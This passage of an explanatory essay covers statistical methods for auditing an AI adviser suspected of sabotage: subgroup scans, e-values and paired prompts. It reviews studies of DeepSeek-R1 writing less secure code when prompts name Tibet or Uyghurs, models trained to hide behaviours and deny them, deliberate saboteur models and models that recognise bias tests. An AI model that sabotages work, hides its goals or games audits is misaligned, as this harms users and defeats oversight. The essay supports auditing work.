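The benchmark column looks much better, but its figures hold only if there are no honest gaps between the adviser and the benchmark. If these gaps vary between suppliers by 4 points, as in the earlier example, the largest gap among 1,000 honest suppliers will typically be about 13 points, and a five-point gap would be far from the top of the list.

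### Writing a list that contains the target

The number of possible contexts grows quickly as the auditor combines more features. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, count every subgroup that an auditor can define by choosing one or more values of each feature. A feature with five values allows 2⁵ − 1 = 31 choices, so four such features give 31⁴, or about 920,000 subgroups. A fifth such feature raises the number to nearly 29 million.

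Suppose the manufacturer's log records 20 suppliers, 12 months and five order sizes. If each feature can take one value or be left open, there are 21 × 13 × 6 = 1,638 contexts. If the target can be any group of suppliers in any group of months and sizes, there are about 133 billion possible targets. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests would raise the number of records needed in the target only about eightfold, but most of those subgroups are far too small to test. A single combination of supplier, month and size contains fewer than two of the year's 2,000 records on average.

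The target may not even be on the list, which is a worse problem. The adviser might favour companies with the same hidden owner, or skew its forecasts only when the buyer mentions that a contract is up for renewal. If the log has no column for ownership or renewals, more records won't reveal the pattern.

A test also needs many more shipments when the group it covers only roughly matches the target. Suppose the adviser biases its advice on only the supplier's large orders, which make up a quarter of its shipments, and the auditor tests all the supplier's orders together. The average bias falls to 1.25 points, and the test needs about 10,500 shipments, 16 times as many as a test of the large orders alone.

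For these reasons, I expect a short list based on motive to be more useful than a long one generated by software. The manufacturer can ask who would gain from bad advice, find out who owns its suppliers, and add those facts to the log before looking at any errors.

### An audit with shuffled decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tried this kind of search on a language model. Their procedure, JANUS, looks for properties of a question that go with wrong answers. Wrong answers aren't the same as biased forecasts, but the search works in the same way:

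1. The auditor lists yes/no properties of the questions, such as whether the input is long, and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, the auditor subtracts the model's error rate on discovery questions without the property from its rate on those with it.
3. The auditor creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the questions. A decoy has as many yeses as the original but no real connection to the errors.
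4. The auditor sets a threshold for the size of the difference. The share of decoys that pass it, multiplied by the number of real properties, estimates how many real properties would pass by chance. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10 percent of the number that actually pass.
5. A property that passes is confirmed if the holdout set shows a difference in the same direction of at least 10 percentage points.

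Suppose, for example, that six of ten real properties and four of 200 decoys pass a threshold. The estimated number of chance findings is then 10 × 4/200 = 0.2, about 3 percent of the six real properties that passed, so the threshold is acceptable.

Repantis and colleagues ran three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In the first, the model had to find a code in a set of linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five of them involved questions that needed a long chain of lookups. The model got 65 percent of those questions wrong, compared with 7.5 percent of the other questions. The researchers had built this difficulty into the questions, so the result shows that JANUS can recover a large, known pattern. JANUS confirmed no properties in the other two audits, which used 150 questions from the public benchmark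 MuSiQue and 115 from LongBench v2.

They then compared JANUS with standard permutation tests, which estimate how large a difference chance would produce if the errors were unrelated to the properties. On the first audit, Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10 percent limit selected the same six properties as JANUS. Stricter versions found two or three. None of the methods found anything in the public benchmarks, so the decoys had no advantage here.

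Decoys led to more false findings when there was nothing to find. Repantis and colleagues tested this by shuffling the errors to remove any real pattern and repeating each audit 50,000 times. With the LongBench settings, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5 percent of audits, compared with 1.4 percent for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the JANUS rate to 3.7 percent. An auditor who can run the standard test has little reason to use decoys.

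The most relevant results for detecting sabotage come from simulations with one planted pattern. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed it.

| Audit size | Properties tested | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference | Difference needed for about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| 150 | 7 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
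| 115 | 41 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The planted property applied to about half the questions, which made it much easier to detect than one that applied to 5 percent. The 10-point minimum in the holdout set is also meant to exclude smaller biases. If the true difference is five points, a larger holdout set makes confirmation less likely, because the measured difference will tend to be closer to five. An auditor looking for a subtle bias would need a lower minimum and far more records.

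The holdout set did prevent one plausible mistake. In a separate analysis of the LongBench questions, the model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions with many names and similar phrases. On the holdout set, the difference was only 5 points. The search had probably found a small or nonexistent effect that looked large by chance.

### Scanning every subgroup

JANUS tests only the properties on its list. Zhang and Neill's method, called bias scan, searches all the subgroups that an auditor can form from the logged features, looking for the one with the worst miscalibration. For each subgroup, it asks how much better the outcomes would fit if the true odds were *q* times the stated odds:

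score = max over *q* of [log *q* × Σ*y* − Σ log(1 − *f* + *qf*)]

Here *f* is the stated probability, *y* is 1 if the event happened, and the sums cover the records in the subgroup. If 35 of the supplier's 100 shipments are late, the best *q* is 1.26, which raises 30 percent to 35. The score is 0.58, the logarithm of 1.8, which was the odds in the earlier comparison of two forecasters on the same shipments.

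Calculating billions of scores would take too long, so the scan starts with a random subgroup and improves it one feature at a time while holding the others fixed. For each feature, it can order the values so that the best set is guaranteed to be one of a few candidates. As *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) explains, the work then grows in proportion to the number of values instead of doubling with each added value. For 20 suppliers, this avoids checking about a million sets. The scan repeats until the score stops rising, then restarts from other random subgroups because it can get stuck on one that is good but not the best.

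The worst of many subgroups will always look bad, even when the adviser is honest, so the auditor needs to know how bad to expect it to look. Zhang and Neill generate artificial outcomes assuming every forecast is correct, run the whole search on them, and record the top score. After many repetitions, they flag the real top score only if few of the artificial ones reach it. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) describes a later scan that uses permutation tests for the same purpose. This correction is often less severe than Bonferroni because overlapping subgroups tend to produce false alarms together. But if the artificial outcomes are independent and the real ones aren't, an event that affects many outcomes at once, such as a port strike, may cause the scan to flag a subgroup as biased.

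Zhang and Neill applied the scan to data on 6,172 people from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among the 1,215 defendants with more than five prior offences, the reoffending rate implied by their scores was 60 percent, but the actual rate was 72 percent. After correcting for prior offences, they scanned again and found a group of 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose predicted rate was 38 percent and actual rate was 21 percent. The group included only women with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Those scores have no obvious connection, so the search may have partly fitted noise. In several datasets, the researchers searched half the data and held out the rest. The biases they found pointed the same way in the held-out half but were smaller.

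In their synthetic tests, the scan looked for a bias in 100 records that multiplied the true odds by about 4.5, so that a stated 30 percent would be a true 66 percent. When they spread the bias across several related combinations of features, the scan detected it about 60 percent of the time, and a standard regression method about 25 percent. The supplier's five-point bias would be much harder to find in the same number of records.

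### Detecting weak signals without locating them

An adviser might instead favour many companies slightly, so that no single one stands out. The statistician John Tukey described the basic idea for detecting this in 1976, with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the number of significant results:

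√*N* × (fraction significant − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

With *N* = 250, the psychologist's score is −0.43. A score of 2 or more would be evidence that at least some of the effects are real.

Suppose a large buyer has 1,000 suppliers with 100 forecasts each, and its adviser shades the forecasts for 100 of them by five points. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level detects each shaded supplier about 30 percent of the time. The auditor should expect 30 true alarms and 45 false ones, for a total of 75, compared with 50 if no forecasts were shaded. The excess is 3.6 standard deviations, which is strong evidence that something is wrong. But the auditor would not know which alarms were real, and a Bonferroni correction would usually flag none of the 100 shaded suppliers.

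*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) extended Tukey's idea. Its statistic, higher criticism, is the largest score across all significance levels up to a chosen maximum. This helps because the auditor does not know in advance which level will show the excess most clearly. Taking the largest score also requires a higher threshold. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) found by simulation that with 1,000 tests, a 5 percent false-alarm rate requires a score of about 4.8, or 3.2 in a version that ignores p-values below 1/*N*.

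In a simulation of a million tests, one in a thousand had a real effect of two standard errors. Higher criticism clearly distinguished the set as a whole from pure noise. On average, fewer than one of the thousand real effects would have passed a Bonferroni threshold.

The 2004 paper gives the size below which no method can detect an effect. For 250 real effects among a million tests, this limit is about 1.7 standard errors, and higher criticism can detect effects down to that size. A method that looks only at the most extreme result needs effects of about 1.9 standard errors. These figures are approximate because the theory describes what happens as the number of tests grows without limit. When there are fewer than about 30 real effects among a million tests, looking only at the most extreme result works just as well as higher criticism. Higher criticism therefore offers no advantage against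 an adviser that favours a single supplier.

The test is also badly suited to distinguishing sabotage from honest bias, because it checks whether every context is free of bias, and no language model is likely to meet that standard. Donoho and Jin had a similar problem with gene data, where the results varied in ways that pure chance did not predict. They rescaled the results using the observed average and spread. An auditor could do the same, but if the adviser had shaded its advice in many contexts, the rescaling would remove part of the evidence.

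### Checking the log as it grows

A manufacturer will want to test its log every month and stop when the result looks suspicious, but an ordinary test allows for only one look. Each additional look adds another chance of a false alarm, and with unlimited looks the test would eventually flag every honest adviser. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, stopping at the first significant result produced a false alarm in 19.5 percent of studies with up to ten looks and 37.6 percent with up to 100.

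E-values solve this problem. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. For an audit, the null hypothesis is that the adviser has no bias, and the e-value is the amount the auditor would have after betting $1 against that hypothesis.

Suppose the auditor thinks that the adviser says 30 percent when the true risk is 35. Before each shipment, the auditor bets on that claim. As with the odds in the earlier comparison of two forecasters, a late shipment multiplies the auditor's money by 0.35/0.30, or about 1.17, and a punctual one by 0.65/0.70, or about 0.93. When 30 percent is correct, the average multiplier is

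0.30 × (0.35/0.30) + 0.70 × (0.65/0.70) = 1

so the auditor cannot expect to make money from an honest, accurate adviser. A result called Ville's inequality says that the chance of $1 ever growing to $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. Stopping at $20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent.

If the true risk is 35 percent, a typical year turns $1 into about $1.78. The logarithm of the auditor's money grows by an average of

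0.35 × log(0.35/0.30) + 0.65 × log(0.65/0.70) ≈ 0.0058

per shipment. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so reaching $20 takes roughly 3.0/0.0058, or 520 shipments. By my calculation, the auditor has an even chance of getting there within about 400 shipments and an 80 percent chance within about 750. A one-sided test planned for a single look needs about 520 for the same 80 percent, so the freedom to look at any time costs nearly half as many shipments again.

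The auditor must set the odds before knowing the outcome, and overconfident odds lose money. If the auditor challenges the same forecasts at 60 percent, each late shipment doubles the money, but each punctual one multiplies it by only 0.57. If the true risk is 35 percent, the auditor would eventually lose nearly all the money, even though the adviser was biased. Ramdas and Wang therefore recommend choosing bets that maximise the expected logarithm of the winnings. This rule also excludes any bet that could lose everything, because the auditor would have nothing left to bet with.

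E-values are easy to combine. If one manufacturer turns $1 into $4 and stops, a second can continue from $4 with new shipments. If the second multiplies that by five, the total is $20. The combined result remains valid even if the second manufacturer started only because the first result looked promising.

Betting also works when the target is unknown. The auditor can divide the $1 equally among 1,000 suppliers and bet on each separately. If only the bets on one supplier succeed, that stake has to grow 20,000-fold for the total to reach $20, which takes about 1,700 shipments from that supplier. With a million candidates, it takes about 2,900. These are 3.3 and 5.6 times as many shipments as betting on one known suspect requires, and close to the number a Bonferroni search requires.

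### When forecasts overlap

Multiplying the winnings assumes that each bet is settled before the next forecast. If the adviser forecasts four weeks ahead and the manufacturer asks every week, four shipments are always on their way. A strike could delay all four, and the auditor would win four bets because of one event that an honest adviser could not have foreseen.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) addresses this problem for monthly inflation forecasts up to a year ahead, using a solution from *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021). For four-week forecasts, the auditor would rotate bets among four accounts, so that each account's bet is settled before its next one begins. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate with the freedom to stop at any time, the auditor would need the average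 of the four accounts' highest balances to reach about $75 instead of $20.

Grob and colleagues tested several statistical models of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The models' failures clustered in particular periods, such as the global financial crisis and the rise in inflation after the pandemic. A test of the whole record can miss such episodes, especially if errors in opposite directions cancel. If a vendor's update introduced a bias, the auditor's winnings would start to rise around the date of the update, which would help identify the cause.

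### How an audit can finish in 20 observations

The supplier audit takes hundreds of records, but Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20. Their auditor looks for any group of questions that makes up at least 5 percent of the total and on which a model's accuracy falls below a required level. After each result, the auditor updates a prediction of where the model is weakest and uses it to choose the next question. E-values control the false-alarm rate even though the auditor chooses both the questions and when to stop.

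One test used 448 science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The required accuracy was 85 percent, and in the most severe case the model scored 25 to 40 percent on chemistry. An auditor who knew where the failure was could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who had to locate it from the results needed more.

Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts information about housing, drug use and other social needs from clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. Their adaptive auditor learned to focus on the low-accuracy categories without prior information about which they were.

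The supplier example meets only one of the conditions for such a short audit. Its target share is 5 percent, but its bias is five points, not 45 or more. A well-chosen bet against a model that is right 33 percent of the time instead of 85 percent grows more than 100 times as fast per observation as the bet on the supplier's shipments. The manufacturer also can't shorten the audit by choosing which records to examine, because it already has every outcome so far and must wait for more deliveries.

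The study includes a separate test for declaring that a model has passed an audit. In the simulations, auditors who sampled evenly across subjects, or who fixed their strategy after a small trial, often passed models with serious failures. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a pass shows only that this particular audit found nothing.

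## Asking again with one detail changed

An auditor who reads only the log is limited to the questions the manufacturer asked. If the adviser is still available, the auditor can write new ones. The most useful are paired prompts, two requests that differ only in one detail that should not affect the answer. If the answers keep differing in the same direction over many pairs, that detail must be the cause. The auditor doesn't need to know whether any shipment arrived late, and the shipments in the prompts don't have to be real.

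Pairing also removes most of the noise, because both versions describe the same route, order size and season. Suppose the adviser's answers to a repeated question have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 points, and the sample-size formula gives

*n* = 7.84 × 4.2² / 5² ≈ 6

pairs to detect the five-point shading. The test against outcomes needed 660 shipments. If the effect of the detail also varied by 5 points from one shipment to the next, the audit would need about 14 pairs. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, but a few hundred pairs would cost little.

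Choosing the right detail is harder. If only the supplier's name changes, an honest adviser might still change its forecast because it knows something about that supplier. Telling the adviser to ignore what it knows is unlikely to help, given how the models failed Eliseev and Seleznev's tests. A better choice is a detail that changes what the saboteur stands to gain but not the risk of lateness. For example, the manufacturer could still be able to switch suppliers in one version and have already signed the contract in the other. If the forecast is five points lower only when the manufacturer can still switch, and only for this supplier, the adviser's knowledge of the supplier cannot explain the difference.

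### DeepSeek-R1 and the control system in Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the best-known test of this kind, in which the American security company CrowdStrike examined computer code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Customers rely on code much as they rely on advice, although code isn't advice in the narrow sense because it contains no forecast or recommendation. A planted weakness in code can also pass for an ordinary programming mistake. Researchers can look for the weakness immediately, without waiting for a shipment.

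CrowdStrike ran the model itself, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the results. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories. They left each task unchanged and added to the system prompt a phrase saying who the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every task five times in each of 121 configurations, including one with no added phrase, for a total of 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model.

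A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these grades, a person scored 85 randomly chosen responses, and the judge model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

CrowdStrike found that 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added phrase, compared with 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms. It also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the code in detail in its reasoning.

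When CrowdStrike asked the model for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, it wrote passwords or keys directly into the program and produced invalid PHP. Without the mention of Tibet, it wrote a secure version. In a follow-up test, it built a website for a Uyghur group and left the administrators' page open to anyone. Its websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. These examples don't show how much more common the flaws are when the request mentions such a group or place.

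### Testing the headline figure

Each configuration produced 250 responses, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable ones and 19 percent is 47 or 48. If the responses are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 3.8 points

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. The gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, with a p-value near 0.03. That would be significant if CrowdStrike had tested only this phrase, but there were 120 to compare with the baseline. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. Even if none of the phrases had any effect, three or four would typically produce a gap this large in one direction or the other. To pass the corrected threshold, the Tibetan control system would have needed a rate of about 33 percent.

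The headline comparison also changes two details, the type of system and its location. Two months earlier, CrowdStrike gave some results to the *Washington Post*. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8 percent of responses had flaws when the request was for an industrial control system with no political detail, and 42.1 percent did when the Islamic State would be using it. These figures and the later ones may come from different runs or use slightly different definitions of a flaw. If they are comparable, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points.

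| Comparison | Vulnerable code | Difference / standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase, and control system in Tibet | 19% and 27.2% | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Control system, and control system in Tibet | 22.8% and 27.2% | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Control system, and control system for the Islamic State | 22.8% and 42.1% | 3.6 | 0.0003 |

The last row assumes 98 responses for the Islamic State, because the model refused 61 percent of those requests. That row is the only comparison in the table that passes the corrected threshold, but it is the least informative about Chinese politics. Western models won't help the Islamic State either, according to the *Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*. The same report says requests involving Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong were only "somewhat more apt" to produce poor code.

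Assuming independence could make the standard error too large or too small. Some tasks are harder to program securely than others, so five answers to one task tend to be alike. Since both configurations used the same 50 tasks, comparing them task by task would remove the variation due to difficulty. If that were half of the total variation, the 8.2-point gap would be about 3.1 standard errors, with a p-value near 0.002, which is still above the corrected threshold. But if the mention of Tibet mattered a lot for a few tasks and not at all for the rest, the result would depend heavily on which 50 tasks CrowdStrike chose.

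The judge model's mistakes are less worrying. It misgraded roughly eight of the 85 responses, but mistakes that are equally common in both configurations would shrink the gap between them. The mistakes could create a false gap only if the judge graded more harshly when the code mentioned Tibet, which an auditor can prevent by removing place names before grading.

Pooling related configurations would give a much better test. CrowdStrike lists 25 contexts and nine geopolitical options, counting "none" in each. This fits the total of 121 configurations if the 13 named organisations appeared alone and the other 12 contexts appeared with every geopolitical option (13 + 12 × 9 = 121). In that case, about 3,000 responses mention Tibet and another 3,000 cover the same contexts with no political detail, so the two groups differ in only one detail. There would be eight such comparisons instead of 120,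 and each could reliably detect a difference of about four points if the responses were independent.

CrowdStrike's headline result covers one of the 121 combinations. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, Uren (2025) called the result genuinely concerning but suspected cherry-picking. CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the control system, and Uren assumed they were less dramatic. The statistics support that criticism, though they don't show that the effect is absent. Several significant phrases on related subjects would be better evidence than one, but readers need the full set of results to judge.

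### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher writing as gersonkroiz tried to reproduce the finding and failed. The researcher compared two of CrowdStrike's phrases with a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. With 100 responses per phrase, a test would detect an 8.2-point increase from 19 percent only about 28 percent of the time. A second comparison used 282 samples from a public security benchmark and also found no difference. If the rates had matched CrowdStrike's, it would have had about a 64 percent chance of detecting the increase.

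The two studies may not have measured the same thing. The judge model in the replication rated about 85 percent of DeepSeek-R1's code as vulnerable even without a political phrase, which left little room for an increase. The researcher acknowledges having no security background and says CrowdStrike left out details that might matter.

Other companies have reported similar effects in newer models. *What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by the consulting firm Booz Allen, tested four Chinese models and one American one. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and one produced 130 percent more vulnerabilities. But because of refusals, the firm scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, and the study's technical appendix reports no significance tests. Some prompts also changed far more than the user's nationality. The "American"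 version described a defence contractor with strict security standards, while the neutral version didn't mention security.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a cleaner comparison. The security company Hirundo asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder for an app "for a US defense contractor" or "for a Chinese defense contractor", and the American version was 19 percent more likely to be hackable. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let users read one another's secrets. Hirundo says the gaps disappeared after it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Hirundo sells this treatment, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than another vendor's study.

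*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) shows how changing a second detail can produce a false pattern. The researchers asked seven models for code, first in neutral terms and then for eight sectors such as defence, energy and banking. One model returned only empty responses, so they analysed the other six, including DeepSeek-R1. The sector prompts seemed to make code safer, as 11.4 percent of programs were flagged, compared with 14.0 percent for the neutral prompts. But the sector prompts also left out the worked example and the exact list of inputs, and three of the nine tasks had changed. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded two types of vulnerability. When they changed only the terminology, the rate was 13.2 percent. None of the sectors differed significantly from the neutral prompts.

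That study suggests that merely naming an industry has little effect on the security of the code. It doesn't refute CrowdStrike's results, because its prompts did not mention Tibet or any other politically sensitive place. DeepSeek-R1 also produced code for only 43 percent of the prompts.

### When the test changes the answer

Other details that should be irrelevant do affect a model's work. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) added a user's nationality, gender and experience to purely technical programming problems. Across more than 35,000 programs, these details lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 1.54 percentage points and raised GPT-OSS-120B's by several points, but had no systematic effect on security.

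An auditor therefore can't assume that an honest adviser's answers will match exactly. The manufacturer should swap details that nobody has a motive to exploit, such as the names of two minor suppliers, measure how much the answers change, and compare those changes with the gap for the suspected supplier.

The language of the prompt can affect the result. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models from seven companies scenarios that made them choose between two countries. The model from Mistral, a French company, favoured France only when prompted in French, so an audit in English would have missed this preference.

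Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, studied how the form of a test affects its results. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, using job applications, credit files and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. The models rated cases one at a time, made yes/no decisions or ranked four cases at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple testing.

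Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest racial effect on the same rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. If an auditor always listed first the supplier that the adviser is suspected of favouring, the adviser might seem to favour it because of the order alone. The auditor can randomise the order or, better, ask about each supplier in a separate session.

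The models also recognised the obvious tests. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. This doesn't prove they were hiding a preference, because they also ranked the applications equal in every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. But equal rankings in these tests don't show how a model treats candidates who differ in other ways.

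Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison by giving the four candidates different qualifications and balancing these across racial groups over many rankings, so that no single prompt looked like a test. The models then mentioned fairness testing only 2 percent of the time. When the researchers listed it among several possible answers, the models chose it for 70 percent of the disguised sets, but also for 74 percent of sets with no racial difference, so asking a model whether it noticed a test can evidently prompt it to say yes.

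They also planted artificial biases of known size in some of the rankings to check that their method could find them. It estimated a bias of 0.50 places at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the smaller estimate was indistinguishable from zero. An auditor who reports finding nothing should be able to show a check like this.

### Bias hidden in similar totals

When the answer is yes or no, pairing can reveal a bias that the overall rates conceal. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested 24 models on requests for help in gaining power or taking it from somebody else. They sent each request again with the countries of the user and the affected party swapped, and measured the direction of the changes as

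(*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *c*)

where *b* is the number of requests that the model refused only in the first version, and *c* the number that it refused only in the second. The measure runs from −1 to +1, and it ignores all the requests where both versions got the same response.

Suppose a model refuses 150 of 1,000 requests in one version and 134 in the other, including 122 that it refuses in both. The refusal rates differ by 1.6 points, which is only about one standard error if the auditor treats the two sets as unrelated. But the model refuses 28 requests only in the first version (*b*) and 12 only in the second (*c*), so the measure is 16/40 = 0.4. If changes were equally likely in either direction, the standard error of *b* − *c* would be √40, or about 6.3, so the difference of 16 is about 2.5 standard errors.

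When Martorell and colleagues swapped countries on the American and Chinese sides, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 points for any type of request. The paired measure still showed a bias in the requests about power, and its average size, ignoring direction, was 0.14 above chance. They subtracted the chance level because random changes rarely balance exactly, so even an unbiased model with only 10 changed answers would score 0.25 on average. As a check, they swapped pairs of neutral countries and found no bias beyond chance.

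Both American and Chinese models tended to be more willing to help take power from the American side than from the Chinese side, although their developers' nationalities would suggest opposite biases. An auditor who tested only whether each model favoured its maker's country would have missed this.

### Auditors with more access

All these tests start with a suspected detail. Without one, even an auditor who can question the model freely often fails. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not confess to it. An AI investigator then questioned each version and made up to 10 guesses about what it was hiding. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator guessed correctly in 35.5 percent of investigations.

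The most successful tool had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58 percent. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less, and sometimes made results worse. The hardest group of models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and gone through the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on this group was 22.2 percent, and no tool raised it by more than about two percentage points.

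One behaviour closely resembles targeted sabotage. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations of two versions of the model.

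An auditor with only a log has no comparable way to get the model to reveal its target. If no Anthropic researcher had used the model, the log would contain no trace of the favouritism. The manufacturer's own log does contain the affected forecasts, but no single forecast of 30 percent looks suspicious the way unbroken praise does.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing methods in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work without trying to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour. A human auditor used these to identify all five correctly within two hours.

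The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had left clear evidence in individual transcripts, such as statements of their intent, but the harmless models also behaved erratically, so the averages did not distinguish them from these two. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts. A biased supplier forecast can be hidden in a large log in the same way, but reading individual records won't help when each one could be an honest mistake. Treutlein and colleagues say that to catch a model that sabotages in this way, auditors might have to compare average performance across tasks, which their automated auditors do not yet do effectively.

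In the 2025 auditing game that the Foundation for American Innovation describes, the three successful teams had the training data and the weights, but none of AuditBench's tools provided training data. This may partly explain why looking inside the models helped less in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which querying was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

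The fourth team in the 2025 game could only query the model, and had to look for an unknown goal that could have been almost anything. A manufacturer that already suspects one supplier has a much narrower question to investigate, and can do so with a few hundred well-disguised pairs, provided the vendor hasn't replaced the model in the meantime.

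## From a statistical anomaly to a finding of sabotage

Paired prompts might convince the manufacturer that its adviser skews forecasts for one supplier, but they can't show that anyone intended it. Proving intent depends partly on how common sabotage is, which no test of a single adviser can measure.

### What a flag means

Suppose that one adviser in 1,000 is a saboteur. Statisticians call this starting probability the prior. Nobody knows the true figure for AI advisers, so this one is only an illustration. If the audit has 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged adviser is a saboteur:

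(prior × power) / [prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

= (0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.6 percent

If 100 of 100,000 advisers are saboteurs, the audit flags 80 of them, along with about 5,000 of the 99,900 honest advisers. Only about 1.6 percent of flagged advisers are therefore saboteurs. Someone who takes a 5 percent false-alarm rate to mean a 95 percent chance of guilt overstates that chance by a factor of about 60.

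With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the audit flags only about 10 honest advisers, and the probability that a flagged adviser is a saboteur rises to about 89 percent. To keep 80 percent power at that threshold, the manufacturer would need about 1,900 of the supplier's shipments instead of 660.

Even 89 percent is too high, because the false-alarm rate covers only advisers with no bias. An honest adviser with a five-point bias sets off the test just as often as one whose sabotage shifts the advice by five points. The next table assumes that 5 percent of the honest advisers have such a bias in the supplier's favour.

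| Among 100,000 advisers | Flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate | Flagged at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 saboteurs | 80 | 80 |
| 4,995 with an honest bias | 3,996 | 3,996 |
| 94,905 with no bias | 4,745 | 9 |
| Chance that a flagged adviser is biased | 46% | 99.8% |
| Chance that a flagged adviser is a saboteur | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The stricter threshold removes nearly all the flags that are due to luck and none of those due to honest bias. More records would not help, because even an audit with perfect power would flag all 4,995 honestly biased advisers along with all 100 saboteurs, and the chance that a flagged adviser is a saboteur would still be 2 percent. The auditor needs a different kind of evidence to distinguish sabotage from honest bias.

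### How clusters mislead investigators

Hospitals have faced this problem when many patients died under one nurse's care. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), written for the Royal Statistical Society, gives guidance on such cases. Most murder inquiries begin with a known murder, but in these cases investigators also have to establish whether there was a crime, as an auditor does with a biased adviser. The prior probability of such a crime is tiny, since perhaps a dozen cases are proven each year among many millions of healthcare workers.

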